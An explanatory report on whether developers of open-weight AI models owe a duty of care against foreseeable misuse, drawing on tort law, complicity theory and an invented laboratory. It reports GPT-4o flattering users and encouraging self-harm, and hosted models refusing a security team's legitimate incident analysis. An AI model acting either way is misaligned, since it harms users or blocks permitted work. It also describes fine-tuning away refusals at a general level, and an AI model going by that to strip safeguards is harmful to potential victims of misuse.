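# Duty of care for open-weight AI releases: foreseeable misuse, practical mitigations and credible release guidance

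## What an open-weight release changes, and what a duty of care is

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have released models this way. Most people who download them do something useful or at least harmless, but a few use them to defraud, harass or attack others, and by then the developer cannot take the model back. Whether the developer owes anything to the people harmed is a question about its duty of care, which is its moral or legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others.

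### Weights and access

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that a developer's computers adjust during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training is a large one-time expense, but copying the file costs almost nothing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours of processor time on specialised chips. The resulting file is about 65 gigabytes and fits on a single chip of that class. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, such as an ordinary laptop.

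Publishing the weights is one of several ways to let outsiders use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The main steps look like this:

| Form of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| App or programming interface (API) | Send requests and receive answers | Who uses the model, how much, and in which version |
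| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a custom variant on the developer's servers | The same, with less say over how the variant behaves |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Nothing about copies already downloaded |
| Fully open release | All of that, and also study or repeat the training from published data and code | Nothing about copies already downloaded |

Most downloadable models are released without their training data and training code, and some, including Meta's Llama models, carry restrictive licences, though people often call them all "open source". *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build a fully open search agent, points out that an organisation with only the weights can keep training the model it has but cannot start again with a different data mixture or design. These limits matter much less to someone planning harm, since the weights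 alone are enough to run a model and train it further.

That retraining is called fine-tuning. It means training a finished model further, using far less data and computing than the original training did. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a fraudster might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests for scam letters.

A safeguard is any measure that makes a model less useful for harm. Some safeguards are built into the weights, chiefly by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others are added around the model, such as filters that check its inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs a private copy can leave out the filters and can often train away the refusals. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains the American laboratory's decision to publish two models, concedes that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard once the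 weights are public.

### What the releaser loses

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls available to a developer that hosts its own model: it can monitor use, limit the rate of use, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards or shut the model down. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. If it also runs a hosted service, it keeps them over that service, but anyone it bans can download the model instead.

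*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were later downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch. OpenAI had already warned in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models for harm, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

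Platforms can partly recall an open-weight model by taking it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. It does little to stop motivated misusers, because copies remain on private machines and other sites.

Once a model is released, its developer can also no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular act of misuse to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A company that hosts a model can learn from one attack and perhaps stop the next, but a releaser may never hear of either. The releaser therefore has to do almost everything it can about misuse before publication, which is why Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, strongly emphasizes the work that precedes a release.

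Users have overridden the safeguards of hosted models through the developers' own fine-tuning services, so hosting a model does not guarantee safety. Open-weight models are also not instantly usable by everyone, because the large ones need expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight high-end chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more before servers. That cost excludes fewer people than one might expect, because misusers can rent the chips by the hour, and smaller models derived from large ones run on personal computers. Misusers also don't each need the skill to remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues observe that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

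### The people in the chain

There are usually several parties between the laboratory that trains a model and the person it harms. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps them, following a workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-hosting site GitHub. The map is more detailed than most purposes require, and six roles are enough here. The *releaser* trains the model and publishes the weights. A *downstream developer* modifies the model or builds a product on it, as the makers of Meditron did when they adapted Llama to medicine. A *hosting platform*, such as Hugging Face, stores models for download or runs them for users. A *deployer* offers a working service, such as a chatbot, to the public and is often a downstream developer as well. The *misuser* deliberately uses a model to harm the *victim*,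 who may never have used an AI system.

Different parties can act against the same harm in different ways. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, Srikumar and colleagues suggest that releasers screen the training data, that downstream developers add content filters, that platforms act against models tailored to the purpose, and that deployers build in detection and a way for users to report abuse. Social networks can then limit the spread of any images that are still made. But a misuser who runs a model at home avoids the deployer's safeguards, and one who also got the file from a friend avoids the platform's.

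Published models can cause harm through accidents and recklessness as well as deliberate misuse. In its 2024 review of open models, the US telecommunications agency NTIA listed failures of oversight and unclear accountability alongside misuse as routes to harm. A clinic may fine-tune a model on innocent records and weaken its refusals without noticing, or a flaw in one popular model may spread to the many products that other firms build on it. Other people use models recklessly, meaning no harm but taking no care. Only deliberate misuse is at issue here, and it raises a difficulty that accidents do not, because another person's decision to do wrong comes between the release and the injury.

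### Duty of care

This difficulty predates computers. Suppose a roofer leaves a ladder against a house overnight, and a burglar uses it to get in through the neighbour's upstairs window and steal her jewellery. The roofer stole nothing and didn't know the burglar existed. Many people would still say he should have taken the ladder down and chained it up, because burglars do use ladders, a chain costs little, and the neighbour had no say in whether the ladder was left out.

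Those reasons contain the main elements of a duty of care. The harm must be of a kind that a reasonable person in the roofer's position would foresee, though he need not foresee the particular night, thief or window. There must also be some precaution that one can reasonably ask of him. The duty is to take care, not to guarantee success. If he takes the precaution and the burglar defeats it with bolt cutters, he has met his duty even though the neighbour has lost her jewellery. When the law allows a claim for damages is a separate question, and courts are often reluctant to allow one where a third person did the harm on purpose.

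The ladder also helps to pull apart four questions that arguments about responsibility tend to run together.

The burglar is to blame for the burglary. The roofer may deserve some criticism for carelessness, which is a different and smaller fault than theft.

The roofer should take precautions because he can do so easily, and perhaps the neighbour should too, since she could lock her window. The burglar is no less guilty because they had a responsibility to take precautions.

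The burglar should pay if the police catch him and he has any money. Otherwise, the loss has to fall on the neighbour, the roofer or an insurer, and insurers routinely pay for losses that were not their fault.

Who can act depends on the time. At five in the afternoon, the roofer can prevent the whole thing with a padlock. At three in the morning, he is asleep across town, and only the neighbour or a passing patrol can intervene.

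Much writing on open weights uses a single word for all four. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies a released model for harmful purposes. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes it as unclear who should be accountable. Both statements are fair, but either could be about blame, precautions or money, and people who find the answer obvious have probably assumed one of these meanings without saying which.

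A published model differs from the roofer's ladder in three ways. The developer cannot take it back, as the roofer can take back his ladder in the morning. Any number of people in any number of countries can misuse it at once, while only one burglar at a time can use the ladder. Unlike leaving a ladder out overnight, publishing weights also does some good, because it supports research, lets people keep sensitive data on local machines and spares smaller organisations the cost of training a model themselves. The first two differences make care before release more important, and the third makes asking for too much care more harmful.

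### An invented laboratory

This report tests its later arguments on an invented laboratory called Larkfield, which has about two hundred employees. Larkfield has trained a general model that writes and repairs software, answers advanced questions in science and carries out long tasks with little supervision. The model is some months behind the best closed models, roughly level with the leading open-weight ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July that puts this gap at four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Customers have used the model through Larkfield's API for several weeks, with filters and refusal training in place. The company plans to put the weights on a hosting platform next month, along with a smaller version for laptops.

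Nobody at Larkfield wishes anyone harm or knows of any particular person who does, but the staff know what tends to happen after a release. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and there is no reason to think Larkfield's would be an exception. Suppose a stranger publishes a version without refusals, and half a year later a man downloads it, uses it to break into a dental clinic's network and blackmails the patients. Larkfield has never heard of the downstream developer (the stranger), the misuser (the man) or the victims (the patients).

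A laboratory first has to decide whether and when to publish a model's weights. Thinking Machines published the full weights of Inkling in July 2026 but held back the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). That summer, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights last. Larkfield could also release its model in stages, publish the weights at once, or keep the model behind its API permanently.

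People disagree about what Larkfield owes the patients. On one view, only the blackmailer is responsible, and Larkfield owes his victims no more than the maker of any other general-purpose tool would. On a second, Larkfield owes them reasonable care before it publishes, but the blackmailer is still to blame for the blackmail. A stricter view holds that Larkfield should pay for such harm however careful it was, because it chose to create the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would have a laboratory open its weights only as far as it has demonstrated that doing so is safe. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further for the most capable systems, arguing that nobody should openly release their weights.

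## The case for holding only the misuser responsible

The simplest answer to the dental patients is that the blackmailer wronged them and Larkfield did not. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, says that liability normally falls on the person who does something bad, not on the maker of the general-purpose tool he used. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, though states could still enforce general laws, such as fraud laws, against both developers and users.

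People who would hold only the misuser responsible rely on four main arguments. Some of these would only limit the releaser's duty, for instance by showing that a releaser isn't liable for every misuse. An argument against any duty would have to show that Larkfield may publish its model without taking any care.

### The misuser's choice

The blackmailer knew what he was doing, and nobody tricked or forced him. A person who freely decides to commit a crime is solely responsible for it. If earlier suppliers shared the guilt, everyone would be responsible for what strangers did with their help. A locksmith who taught a class, for example, would be responsible for any student who later committed burglary.

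Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a persuasive example. A model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal its contents. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable simply because releasing the model made the theft possible.

Howard goes further and concludes that developing a model cannot be a harmful activity, because a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others and does nothing until somebody uses it. Even if that is true of training, the patients' complaint is about publication, which gave the blackmailer access to the model.

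The misuser's free choice settles who is guilty of the blackmail, but not whether Larkfield should have taken precautions. The same is true of the roofer's ladder. Ramakrishnan's example has the same limit, since he is arguing against making developers pay however careful they were. He calls the opposite extreme, that they should never be liable for enabling misuse, "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". The argument from choice would remove the duty of care only if one person's decision to do wrong removed everyone else's reasons to take care, which few people believe in the ladder case.

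### Motors, pencils and models

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, has made the best-known case for leaving alone the makers of base models, which are general models that nobody has yet built into a product. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) distinguishes technologies, which people can apply to many problems, from applications, which are designed to meet particular customers' needs. An electric motor is a technology, and it becomes part of an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Regulators can tell whether a blender is safe by examining the blender, but not by examining its motor. Ng argues that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, which would prevent people from making dialysis machines as well as bombs.

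Ng was attacking SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of large models potentially liable for extreme harms, such as those causing $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Ng did support other regulation. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum, he asked for rules on medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars, and for more transparency from companies with very many users. He would therefore hold the makers of applications responsible as well as misusers. But he rejected model size as a measure of danger. He argued that a 100-horsepower motor and a 2-horsepower motor can both run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so the authorities should regulate the laboratory.

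The research company Answer.AI, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), likened a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. For some uses a textbook is a closer comparison, because a model often supplies only advice. Ng observed that ChatGPT can offer sensible tips on winning an Olympic medal but that winning one remains really hard, and he thought the same was true of building a bioweapon.

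The best support for all these comparisons is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They consider a persuasive email that could serve equally well for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). A model can write this email without malfunctioning or breaking any rule. Because the harm depends on who sends the email and why, they argue that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output.

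Ng's argument relies heavily on the fact that nobody can guarantee that a model will be harmless. In TIME he added that a computer maker cannot guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack a bank, and a pencil maker cannot guarantee that no one will use its pencils to write illegal speech. He is right, but a duty of care does not require a guarantee. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* made this point about the bill, which referred only to reasonable care and evolving standards.

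The distinction between technologies and applications also works less well for open weights than for motors. A blender that contains a motor has a manufacturer whom regulators can inspect. A blackmailer can build his own application at home from the published model, which leaves regulators no company to inspect. Rules for applications would still cover hospitals and banks, but these are unlikely to use a model for blackmail.

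A model's contribution can also differ from a motor's, because a motor gives a bomb maker mechanical power he could get from many suppliers, while a capable model may give him skill he lacks. A textbook can explain how attackers enter a network, but Larkfield's model could carry out much of the attack. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that nobody can list all the uses of a general model, let alone regulate them one at a time. He said that the model itself is the source of the most extreme risks and that governments have to regulate it directly, but he accepted rules on applications for other risks. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024) reaches a similar compromise, with some safety measures belonging in the model and others in the system around it.

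A model's generality does limit what anyone can fairly ask of its developer. Ramakrishnan accepts that misuse becomes harder to foresee or insure against as a model's range of uses widens. It would be unreasonable to blame Larkfield for failing to stop every phishing email that looks just like an advertisement. Checking whether the model can break into networks unaided is a much narrower task, and the model's many harmless uses are no reason to skip it.

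### Control and the decision to publish

Many opponents of duties on releasers argue that responsibility should depend on control. The releaser does not choose the user, the purpose or the target, and after release it cannot switch off the model. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked legislators to limit developers' obligations to cases where they have control, and warned that otherwise liability for downstream uses would make open releases unviable.

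Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website-building system Drupal, developed this idea in *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026). He wrote it in July 2026, after US officials had reportedly considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and he firmly supported open weights. His first example is Drupal. If someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, the site's owner is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project is not responsible merely because the owner used its code. But the project does control how it handles security flaws. When someone privately reports a flaw, the project's security team keeps it quiet while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade.

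Buytaert divides responsibility for AI in the same way. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse, and product builders are responsible for the data, tools and permissions they give a model. Hosting platforms are responsible for showing where a file came from and whether it is intact. Model developers are responsible for testing and for the decision to release.

That last item is the main weakness in the argument that a lack of control excuses the releaser. Larkfield may have no control over the blackmailer in September, but in February it decides whether to publish, in what form and after which tests, knowing that publishing will end its control. Giving up control is not wrong in itself, since every seller does it, but a company cannot use the resulting lack of control to excuse a careless decision to publish.

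Buytaert accepts this, so his position is more moderate than his title might suggest. He compares AI to road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar differs from Larkfield because a drunk customer's choices are less free than the blackmailer's, but the example still shows that several people can be responsible for the same harm.

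He is much more reluctant to let governments block a release. He would first require clear evidence that publication would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking publication would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move it to another country or website. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

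On this test, the risk to the dental patients could never justify a government ban on Larkfield's release. Larkfield would still be responsible for how it tested the model and for choosing to publish it. It also needs far less evidence to postpone its own release by a month than a government needs to forbid one. Applied consistently, the argument from control therefore implies that Larkfield has no duty to monitor private copies or repair them remotely, and that its duty lies mainly in the period before publication.

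### Benefits the releaser does not collect

The last argument is economic. A company that publishes weights gives away most of the value it creates, so if it also has to pay for the harm, it may stop publishing even when the public gains far more than it loses. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 230 signatories, describes start-ups, universities and public institutions building on advanced models without training their own. Many signatories sell products or services that depend on such models, but the savings are real. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* cites a founder who said open models had cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to zero.

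Other benefits are harder to value in money. Outsiders who have the weights can audit a model without relying on its developer's word, and can look for hidden failures or planted back doors before a hospital or public agency adopts it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that outside scrutiny of digital technology has often revealed problems that developers missed. They add that weights make this scrutiny possible but do not ensure that anyone does it, and that weights reveal little about the data or labour behind a model.

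Some safety research cannot be done through a hosted service. Researchers who study how a model works internally need to inspect and alter its weights. Others need a fixed copy to repeat an experiment after the company retires the model. Kapoor and colleagues also mention researchers who simulated human behaviour, including abusive speech, which most hosted models would suppress. But researchers who study how biases pass from training data into a model need the data as well as the weights.

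Running a model locally protects privacy. A clinic can use one on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and a bank can do the same with customer accounts.

Local use can also help defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. After AI agents attacked its systems, Hugging Face asked hosted models to analyse the attackers' commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so it did not have to send the stolen credentials and other evidence to an outside provider. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

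The case is persuasive about defenders' needs, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers. Hugging Face did not know whether the attackers had themselves used an open-weight model. In reply to the open letter, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, said that attackers might benefit at least as much. He was most worried about biology, where a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence against it would take years. Even so, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

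Open weights also help people large firms neglect. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research laboratory, said at the World Economic Forum's *State of Gen AI* (2023) that her team was releasing Aya, a multilingual model, because most models put English first. Local developers can adapt published models to their own languages without waiting for a large company to see a market. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) counted over 38,000 published derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

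Brooks, a former policy head at the image-model company Stability AI, wrote in the online magazine AI Frontiers that he fears a "digital feudalism" in which everyone rents essential tools from a few companies. Ng described an example in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, from June 2026. Anthropic had barred developers from using Claude Fable 5 to build competing language models. The US government then required a licence for any foreign national to use it, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Nobody can switch off a model that is already on a customer's own computers. Open weights will not remove every such dependence, though, because, as Brooks acknowledges, very few companies can afford to train a leading model.

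How far these benefits count against a duty depends on what the duty requires. Suppose Larkfield's release would be worth $100 million to the world, of which Larkfield would collect $10 million, and misusers would do $30 million of damage. If Larkfield had to pay for all the damage, it would lose $20 million by publishing, so it would keep the weights private and the world would miss a net gain of $70 million. Now suppose that a $2 million precaution would prevent $12 million of the damage. If Larkfield had to pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, it would take the precaution, publish the model and still gain $8 million. If it were never liable, it could save the $2 million and leave other people with $12 million in avoidable losses.

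A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI defends making developers pay for all the harm they cause, on the grounds that a model that creates more value than harm should still be profitable to build. That holds only when developers can collect enough of the value, and a company that gives its weights away usually can't. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines, where liability has probably driven some very useful products off the market. The argument from benefits is therefore strong against strict liability but much weaker against a duty of care, under which a releaser can weigh the public's gains when deciding which precautions are reasonable.

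Brooks also worries that a vague duty of care could discourage open releases in particular. Courts and legislators disagree about what reasonable care means, and a closed developer can comply more easily because it still controls its model. He wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and to restrict them only on confident evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable with most technologies because governments can restrict them later, but with published weights the evidence may arrive too late to act on.

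He does accept some precautions, however. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document a decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. These duties are substantial but would preserve nearly all the benefits of open models.

Even a delay need not destroy those benefits. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that permanent limits on access would fail because the cost of reproducing a given ability falls quickly, and that enforcing them would threaten people's freedom. But she values the months or years between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its open release, because defenders can use that time to prepare. She writes that opponents of permanent limits often stop after showing that the limits would not work, which leaves the problem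 of misuse unsolved.

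## The case that releasers owe care without sharing the blame

Larkfield can agree that the blackmailer alone is guilty of blackmail and still owe the dental patients some care before it publishes. The argument for this middle view runs as follows:

1. The misuser commits the wrong.
2. The releaser neither intends the wrong nor joins in it.
3. The releaser can foresee that people will misuse the model in certain ways.
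4. The releaser can make that misuse rarer or less harmful at modest cost.
5. Sometimes only the releaser can act before the harm happens.
6. People who can cheaply reduce a serious risk that their own conduct creates ought to do so.
7. So the releaser ought to take those precautions.

The first two premises incorporate most of what a releaser's defenders say about guilt. The duty comes from the other premises, and the sixth is the moral principle that links the facts to the obligation. The principle is modest because it covers only people whose own conduct adds to the risk. A passer-by who notices the roofer's ladder may have no duty to move it. Anyone who rejects the principle altogether has to accept that it would be permissible for the roofer to leave the ladder out even if a padlock cost him nothing.

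### The blackmailer's choice

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of how a later person's choice affects an earlier person's responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, sets out their rule. A person who creates a situation normally escapes criminal responsibility for the result if someone else freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits it and the two are not acting together, as in the blackmailer's case.

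Honoré defended this kind of limit in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* by arguing that people need successes and failures of their own. If everyone who made an outcome possible had an equal share in it, a student's exam result would belong as much to her parents and her doctor as to her. Everyone who made the blackmail possible would likewise share equally in the guilt for it.

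Like the argument from choice, the rule settles only the question of guilt. Honoré himself notes that the law often holds people responsible for giving others the opportunity to do harm. Weinrib (2018) discusses an English case similar to the roofer's, *Stansbie v Troman*, in which a decorator went out to buy wallpaper and left the house unlocked, and a thief ransacked it. The thief chose as freely as the blackmailer did, yet the court held the decorator liable. The decorator was working in the house, whereas Larkfield has never dealt with the patients, so the case shows only that a criminal's free choice does not always cancel someone else's earlier duty.

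The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that Hart and Honoré gave free choice too much weight. In his view, the more predictable a person's behaviour is, the less it breaks the causal link to whoever acted earlier, even if the behaviour is voluntary. That counts against Larkfield, whose staff expect some misuse. But Feinberg also considered how strongly the first person prompted the second. When a slight and commonplace stimulus is enough to make someone act, that person's own character explains most of what they do. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry, similarly suggests that people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they merely give them an opportunity. Larkfield gave the blackmailer only an opportunity. Even on Feinberg's view, then, responsibility for the blackmail is overwhelmingly the blackmailer's, and Larkfield's expectation of misuse bears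 mainly on how much care it should have taken.

### Contributing without joining

Larkfield does not join in the wrong, but that protects it less than one might expect. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, distinguish joining a project from contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Lepora and Goodin argue that a person can likewise be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to succeed, if she contributes voluntarily and knows, or culpably fails to know, that she is contributing and that the act is wrong.

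Larkfield publishes voluntarily and knows that blackmail is wrong, but it is less clear whether it knows that it is contributing to it. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, a man hands Sam a match knowing that Sam will use it to do wrong. Larkfield knows only that some of its many downloaders will do harm. But culpable ignorance counts too, so Larkfield is not excused if it refuses to find out. It is safest to assume that the company has what Lepora and Goodin call "a case to answer".

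A person with a case to answer may have a very good answer. A review of the book, *On Complicity and Compromise, Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than 1,700 Jews. Complicity on this account comes in degrees, and an online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the measure of blame as a formula:

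blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × extent of contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Larkfield shares none of the blackmailer's purpose, so the second half is zero, but the first half, its contribution, may not be. That contribution counts for less because several other people make choices between publication and the blackmail, and for more because Larkfield cannot reverse publication.

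The formula measures blame before considering any justification. Larkfield's justification would be the good that the release does. If precautions would have reduced the harm while keeping nearly all the benefits, those benefits do not justify the harm that Larkfield could have avoided. A releaser that has taken reasonable care can therefore justify the release to the patients much better than one that has not. The middle view should claim only that Larkfield does not share the blackmailer's blame, since Larkfield can still be blamed for its own lack of care.

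### Responsibility for what happens next

A person can also be responsible for preventing future harm without being to blame for past harm. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) developed this idea from the example of sweatshops. Clothing brands often do not own the factories they use, and they can truthfully say that other people mistreat the workers. Young would still punish the factory managers and the thugs they hire, but she argues that their guilt does not absolve the brands, or even the shoppers, who share a responsibility to change the system that keeps producing these injuries. Closing one bad factory does not change that system, since two more are likely to open elsewhere.

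Arresting the blackmailer would also leave the stripped model available to other blackmailers. Larkfield would still have reason to warn clinics and prepare its next release differently, whether or not it had done anything wrong the first time.

Young's theory does not fit the case exactly. She was writing about injustices to which so many people contribute, mostly while following accepted rules, that nobody can trace one person's share. Blackmail has an identifiable criminal, and Larkfield's contribution was a single decision by one company. The theory better fits the open-weight industry as a whole, because its practices make some kinds of misuse easier whichever laboratory's model a criminal picks.

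Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, also disagrees with Young, arguing that taking part in the process that causes the harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for this responsibility. If he is right, closed laboratories and governments may have to help protect clinics too. Larkfield would still have a duty, because it both takes part and has the means to help.

### Who is best placed to act

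Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of law, proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that when several people could each prevent an accident, its cost should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* explains that this is the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and then to act on the comparison. It describes how a Venetian court used the idea in 2003, after a schoolgirl fell against the glass wall of a gymnasium. The school could have fitted unbreakable glass, as it did after the accident, while the girl could have protected herself only by missing the class.

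The idea of the cheapest avoider is useful once we set aside people who will not take care whatever anyone asks of them, and whom the police may never find. Otherwise, the cheapest avoider of a blackmail would be the blackmailer. Among the remaining parties, who is best placed to act depends on the precaution. A clinic can best secure its own passwords, and a hosting platform can best remove a stripped copy from its site. Only Larkfield and any testers it invites can examine the model before publication, so only they can discover in time what it can do.

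None of this shows that Larkfield wronged anyone. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, observes that Calabresi changed the question from whether one person should compensate another to what society should do about accidents. Coleman came to think that this change had done more harm than good, partly because it puts the costs of an accident first, when what matters most may be that one person violated another's rights.

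Calabresi's idea also supports a stricter rule than the middle view, because he wanted the cheapest avoider to pay without any inquiry into whether it should have prevented the particular injury. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, drew a milder conclusion in its comments on draft US guidance for AI developers. It favoured a duty to take reasonable measures against foreseeable risks, in line with the developer's control over users, and opposed liability for every harmful outcome. Larkfield's being well placed to act is a good reason to expect it to take precautions, but making it pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented needs a further argument.

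### A patch and a scam letter

Suppose Larkfield's testers remove the refusals from a copy of the model and find that it can break into the record-keeping software many dental clinics use, through a previously unknown flaw. They expect misusers to do $8 million of damage this way. Larkfield reports the flaw to the software's maker, waits three weeks for a patch and then releases the model. The wait costs $300,000 and prevents only $6 million of the damage, because some clinics are slow to install patches.

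This is about as clear a case for a duty as one could find. The precaution works even against people who strip the model's safeguards, because it changes the clinics' software and leaves the model alone. The maker could have fixed the flaw itself but did not know about it. The sums also pass the test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

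B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss and P is the probability of the loss. Since the patch would not prevent all the damage, the right comparison is between its cost and the expected loss it prevents: $300,000 against $6 million.

Now suppose swindlers might use the model to write convincing letters. Larkfield cannot remove this ability without ruining the model for honest letter writers, and no patch will protect the people who receive the letters. Only withholding the model would help. If, as in the earlier example, the damage were $30 million and the release were worth $100 million, withholding the model would cost over three times what it saved. Reasonable care does not require that, although Larkfield could still warn banks about the kinds of letters the model writes well.

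Withholding the weights can be right when the danger is much greater. If publication added a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion, ten times the value of the release, so Larkfield should keep the weights private. The argument from cheap precautions is not enough to justify this by itself, because giving up the release would mean losing $100 million in value. The stronger principle needed is that people may not impose a risk on others that far exceeds the good their action does.

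Coleman's complaint about costs also applies to these sums, because they weigh the victims' losses against other people's gains, though the victims never agreed to the exchange. Larkfield therefore owes the victims, at a minimum, any precaution that saves more than it costs, and a favourable total does not by itself show that it has treated them fairly.

### If someone else would publish anyway

Larkfield may reply that its restraint would be pointless because another laboratory will soon publish a similar model. This is often a good point about outcomes. Lepora and Goodin measure how central a contribution is by the share of likely paths to the wrong that require it, weighted by probability. If swindlers would have found an equally good model elsewhere in nine cases out of ten, Larkfield's model is essential in only one. Withholding it would then prevent about $3 million of the $30 million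 in damage, which makes withholding even harder to justify.

The patch, by contrast, protects clinics against every model that could have found the flaw, including the rival's. The prospect of a rival release is therefore no reason to skip the patch and some reason to release it sooner.

Whether a rival's plans affect what Larkfield may do is a separate question. A review of Gregory Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* considers a dealer who sells an assassin his rifle when other dealers would have sold him a similar one. If their willingness to sell excused a dealer who knew what the rifle was for, his willingness would equally excuse them, and nobody in town would do wrong by arming a killer. Lepora and Goodin's firing squad has the same structure. Four marksmen hit the victim's heart at once, so each can truthfully say that the victim would have died without his shot, but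 few people would conclude that none of them killed anyone.

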